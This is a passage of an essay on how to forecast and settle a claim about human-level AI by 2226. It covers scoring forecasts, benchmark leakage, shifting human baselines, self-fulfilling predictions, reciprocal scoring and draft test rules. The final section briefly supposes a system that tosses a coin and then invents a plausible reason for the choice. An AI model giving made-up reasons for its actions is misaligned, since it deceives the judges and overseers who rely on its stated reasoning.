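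More questions would help. If 94 percent were the right probability for every question of this kind, it would take about 17 independent questions, on average, for the results to favour the forecaster who gave that figure by 20 to 1. A weather forecaster can get 17 results in under three weeks, but this event has only one deadline. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes around 100 questions to reliably tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

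Evidence against the claim can build up before 2226 if forecasters give a curve of probabilities over time instead of a single number. The curves behind the two figures put the chance of success by 2100, which some of today's children will live to see, at about 80 and 45 percent. If there is still no such machine in 2100, that evidence will favour the second forecast by about 2.7 to 1. By their own curves, the first forecaster would have to lower her figure for 2226 from 94 to 69 percent, and the second from 70 to 46.

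### Tests that wear out

A published test of adaptability gradually becomes a test of skill, because developers can train for it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90. Three years later, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. But when other researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions before.

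Keeping the questions secret helps, but they can still leak, because many of the best models run only on their developers' computers and testers have to send the questions there. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges this risk for the puzzles used to test commercial models, and describes another set that has never been sent out. Even complete secrecy isn't enough if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones. The best remedy is to keep replacing the questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month or that a program generates at the moment of testing, run by organisations outside the leading AI companies.

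Researchers cannot easily show that a test is unlike anything a machine has seen before. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried hard to make its games unlike existing ones, yet ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models kept explaining the games in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, which often led to bad moves. A stronger model might find a comparison that works, and it would then be hard to tell how much the model had adapted and how much it had remembered. Researchers can search training data for exact copies of a test question, but they have no agreed way to decide how much resemblance is too much.

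Chollet said in 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This is a better standard than a score on one benchmark because people can keep devising new tests. But nobody can prove that no such task exists. A year without a new one might only mean that the people looking lacked imagination, so a usable version would need a time limit, such as five years in which nobody wins a large prize for finding one.

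### A human standard that moves

A machine's score relative to people also depends on which people researchers compare it with. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent against a standard set by the second-best of ten first-time players on each game. ARC Prize later based the standard on the median player, and the same model scored 0.50 percent. The new standard probably explains the difference.

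Unpredictability has no fixed human standard, because programs such as Centaur are getting better at predicting what people do. In the experiment described earlier, programs guessed people's zeros and ones correctly 64 percent of the time, which left 0.94 bits of uncertainty per choice. If a program in 2126 is right 80 percent of the time, it will leave 0.72 bits. An AI system whose choices have 0.8 bits of uncertainty would be more predictable than people by the 0.94-bit standard and less predictable by the 0.72-bit standard, even if neither the system nor people had changed.

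The best remedy is to test people and machines on the same day, with the same predictor and equally long records of their past behaviour. Better prediction methods will then usually affect both sides, though they may not affect them equally. Companies have strong reasons to predict their customers, and engineers can examine the inside of a machine in ways they can't with a person. Which of the two is harder to predict could therefore change from one decade to the next.

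People will change too, partly because they use AI. An adult in 2226 may need an AI system's help at every step to cope with an unfamiliar city. If millions of people ask the same few models for advice, their choices may become more alike and easier to predict. A machine could then match people mainly because people had become less adaptable and less surprising. Human performance was already shifting before modern AI. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century.

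Researchers could test a large sample of adults working without AI now, and keep the tests and results sealed for later comparison. According to Sarma and colleagues, existing human baselines often lack the rigour and transparency needed for reliable comparisons, so such a baseline would be useful soon as well as in 2226. But a sealed test can't be updated, and a kitchen designed to be unfamiliar in 2026 may be familiar from history books two centuries later.

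### Already here, or never

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine succeeds at it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought that beating the world champion would require real intelligence, but after Deep Blue did it, they called the win fast calculation.

Changing a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable. Chess turned out to require much less adaptability than people had assumed, so it made sense to stop using it as a test. But a critic who can always add another requirement will never have to admit that the claim came true.

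In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for AGI. When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score that September, ARC Prize didn't declare it AGI, consistent with its position from the start that a perfect score would not prove this. The tests ARC Prize is considering next, of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, are more questionable. Most adults have never made an original discovery, so a machine could fail a test of innovation and still be as adaptable as the average person.

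Some industry leaders make the opposite mistake of saying that the goal has already been reached. After Astra's release, NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

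On 20 November 2026, a researcher at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two days later, Elon Musk went further and announced that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, he didn't say which model he meant or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is more relevant to adaptability than a proof is, because it concerns how much practice a learner needs.

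Writing the criteria down in advance and naming a judge would avoid both mistakes. A 2022 forecasting tournament did this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The question is easy to settle, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's judgment. A forecast for 2226 would need a panel that replaces its members as they die, and later members might interpret the criteria differently.

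### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AI can influence the outcome it predicts, because the people who build, fund or regulate AI may act on it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving. Chipmakers then planned around it because they expected to fall behind if they didn't. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

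Some forecasters want their forecasts to influence events. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted AGI by 2028 or 2029. The previous December, he had said it could be five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may believe his forecasts, but if they lead to strict regulation, they could delay AGI.

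Suppose that optimism attracts investors, so that publishing a probability *p* makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.3*p*. A forecaster who publishes 60 percent raises the true probability to 78 percent, which makes her forecast too low. Her forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.6 + 0.3*p*, which gives about 86 percent. If high forecasts instead cause alarm and lead to bans, so that the true probability is 0.9 − 0.3*p*, the only accurate forecast is about 69 percent. A forecaster can therefore allow for her influence only if she knows how people will react.

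Forecasts can influence how AI develops, but few investors will fund a project because of a forecast for 2226, so most of this influence will come from forecasts with earlier dates. Warnings that AI will be unpredictable are especially likely to prevent what they predict, since they give developers a reason to make their machines more predictable. Forecasters could remove this influence by sealing their predictions and opening them later, but then nobody could use the forecasts to make decisions now.

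### What can be tested sooner

The most obvious solution is to score forecasters on events with earlier dates. The tournament that included the question about Bostrom asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 that now have answers. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

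The institute also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. That result concerns risks to humanity, not the date of human-level AI, and 38 questions are well short of 100. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people who forecast three years ahead accurately can also forecast two centuries ahead. More questions from the tournament will have answers in 2030.

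Conditional forecasts link the near future to 2226 more directly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that by 2040 a robot will learn to work in unfamiliar kitchens as fast as the average adult. She gives the claim about 2226 a 97 percent chance if that happens and 85 percent if it doesn't. Her overall figure is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.85, or about 92 percent, and in 2040 she has to move to one of the two conditional figures. This stops her from explaining away a failure, though it doesn't show that either figure is right. A milestone is useful for this only if the two figures are far apart.

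Conditional forecasts are easy to misread when the condition is a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during a pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure masks save lives. Similarly, governments may ban advanced AI only when it is close. A forecaster could then think human-level AI is more likely by 2226 if there is a ban in the 2030s than if there isn't, even though she expects the ban to delay it.

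Karger and colleagues also propose a method, called reciprocal scoring, for scoring forecasts that nobody can check. They divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer she gets, the more she earns. If she expects the other team to look for the truth, her best strategy is to look for it too.

A prize for agreement can reward a lazy answer as much as a careful one. In one of their examples, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They win the prize if they all give the same number, whichever it is. The lazy answers fail if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the careful modelling, and expects any others who do it to reach the same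 number.

A large prize can also pull a forecaster away from her own opinion. In a simple model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares both about the truth and about the prize, and her best forecast is

*f* = (*α* × her own estimate + *π* × what she expects others to say) / (*α* + *π*)

where *α* is how much she cares about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize. If her own estimate is 90 percent, she expects the others to say 60, and *π* is three times *α*, she should say 67.5 percent. Karger and colleagues hope to avoid this by choosing forecasters who trust one another's judgement.

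They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who predicted things such as the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group earned prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and another for matching the actual results. The two groups were about equally accurate by the main measure, though the first did slightly worse by a second one. Both did better than a group with no reward for accuracy. The paper had not gone through peer review, and all the questions had answers within four weeks.

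In a second, less reassuring study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various policies would save during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was small.

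So two panels can agree and both be wrong. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests this could happen if everyone finds the same research paper and copies it. Reciprocal scoring would also have penalized anyone who foresaw the recent progress in AI, if her score had depended on matching superforecasters who didn't. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method's benefits may not extend beyond one to five years. It can give a panel forecasting 2226 a reason to think carefully, but it can't show that the panel is right.

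The same post describes a chain of betting markets. Traders today would bet on the odds that a market five years from now will give for the 2226 outcome, traders in that market would bet on the next one's odds, and so on. The chain would need forty markets to reach the deadline. Each bet would settle within five years, so a trader could profit from noticing something that others will notice later. But a mistake that nobody noticed could persist until the last market, the only one that pays according to what happened.

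### Draft rules for 2226

To settle the claim, judges would need written resolution criteria. Since the claim combines two traits, one system should have to meet both of the following sets by 31 December 2226. For adaptability:

1. After the developers have finished the system, an independent panel writes 100 new tasks, half of them physical, that take ordinary adults between ten minutes and a week to learn.
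2. Randomly chosen adults and copies of the system each attempt ten of the tasks in a row. They get the same instructions and tools, may remember what they learned from earlier tasks, and get no outside help.
3. On at least half of the tasks, the system needs no more practice than the median adult, and it fails no more tasks than a typical adult does.
4. A different panel repeats the test with new tasks within two years and gets the same result.

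People could still dispute the outcome. If the system had practised in millions of simulated kitchens, critics would say the tasks weren't new to it. The rules also don't say whether running a simulation during the test counts as practice. A system that learned all the mental tasks quickly and all the physical ones very slowly would pass, although few people would call it as flexible as a person. If it dropped an egg, judges might disagree about whether it had failed to adapt or its fingers weren't dexterous enough.

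For unpredictability:

1. A hundred randomly chosen adults and 100 copies of the system, each with a month of separate experience, face the same 200 everyday decisions, with no fixed list of options.
2. Someone who has worked with the person or copy for that month, and the best prediction program available, each give probabilities for what it will do. Neither has another copy of the system or its random seed.
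3. Using whichever forecasts are better, the median copy causes at least as many bits of surprise per decision as the median adult.
4. Judges who don't know which decisions came from machines find that the copies' choices and stated reasons make sense as often as people's do.

The number of bits depends on how finely the rules divide up the possible decisions. Predicting whether someone will cook or eat out involves at most 1 bit, but predicting which of 64 dishes they will choose can involve 6. A system with predictable habits and varied details might fail under rules that count only the broad choice and pass under rules that count the dish. A month is also an arbitrary period, since a husband of twenty years can predict his wife much better than a new colleague can.

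The fourth rule is meant to exclude machines that act at random, but it may fail. A system could toss a coin and then invent a good reason for the result. People sometimes make up reasons for their choices afterwards too, and the judges would have no reliable way to tell an invented reason from a real one.
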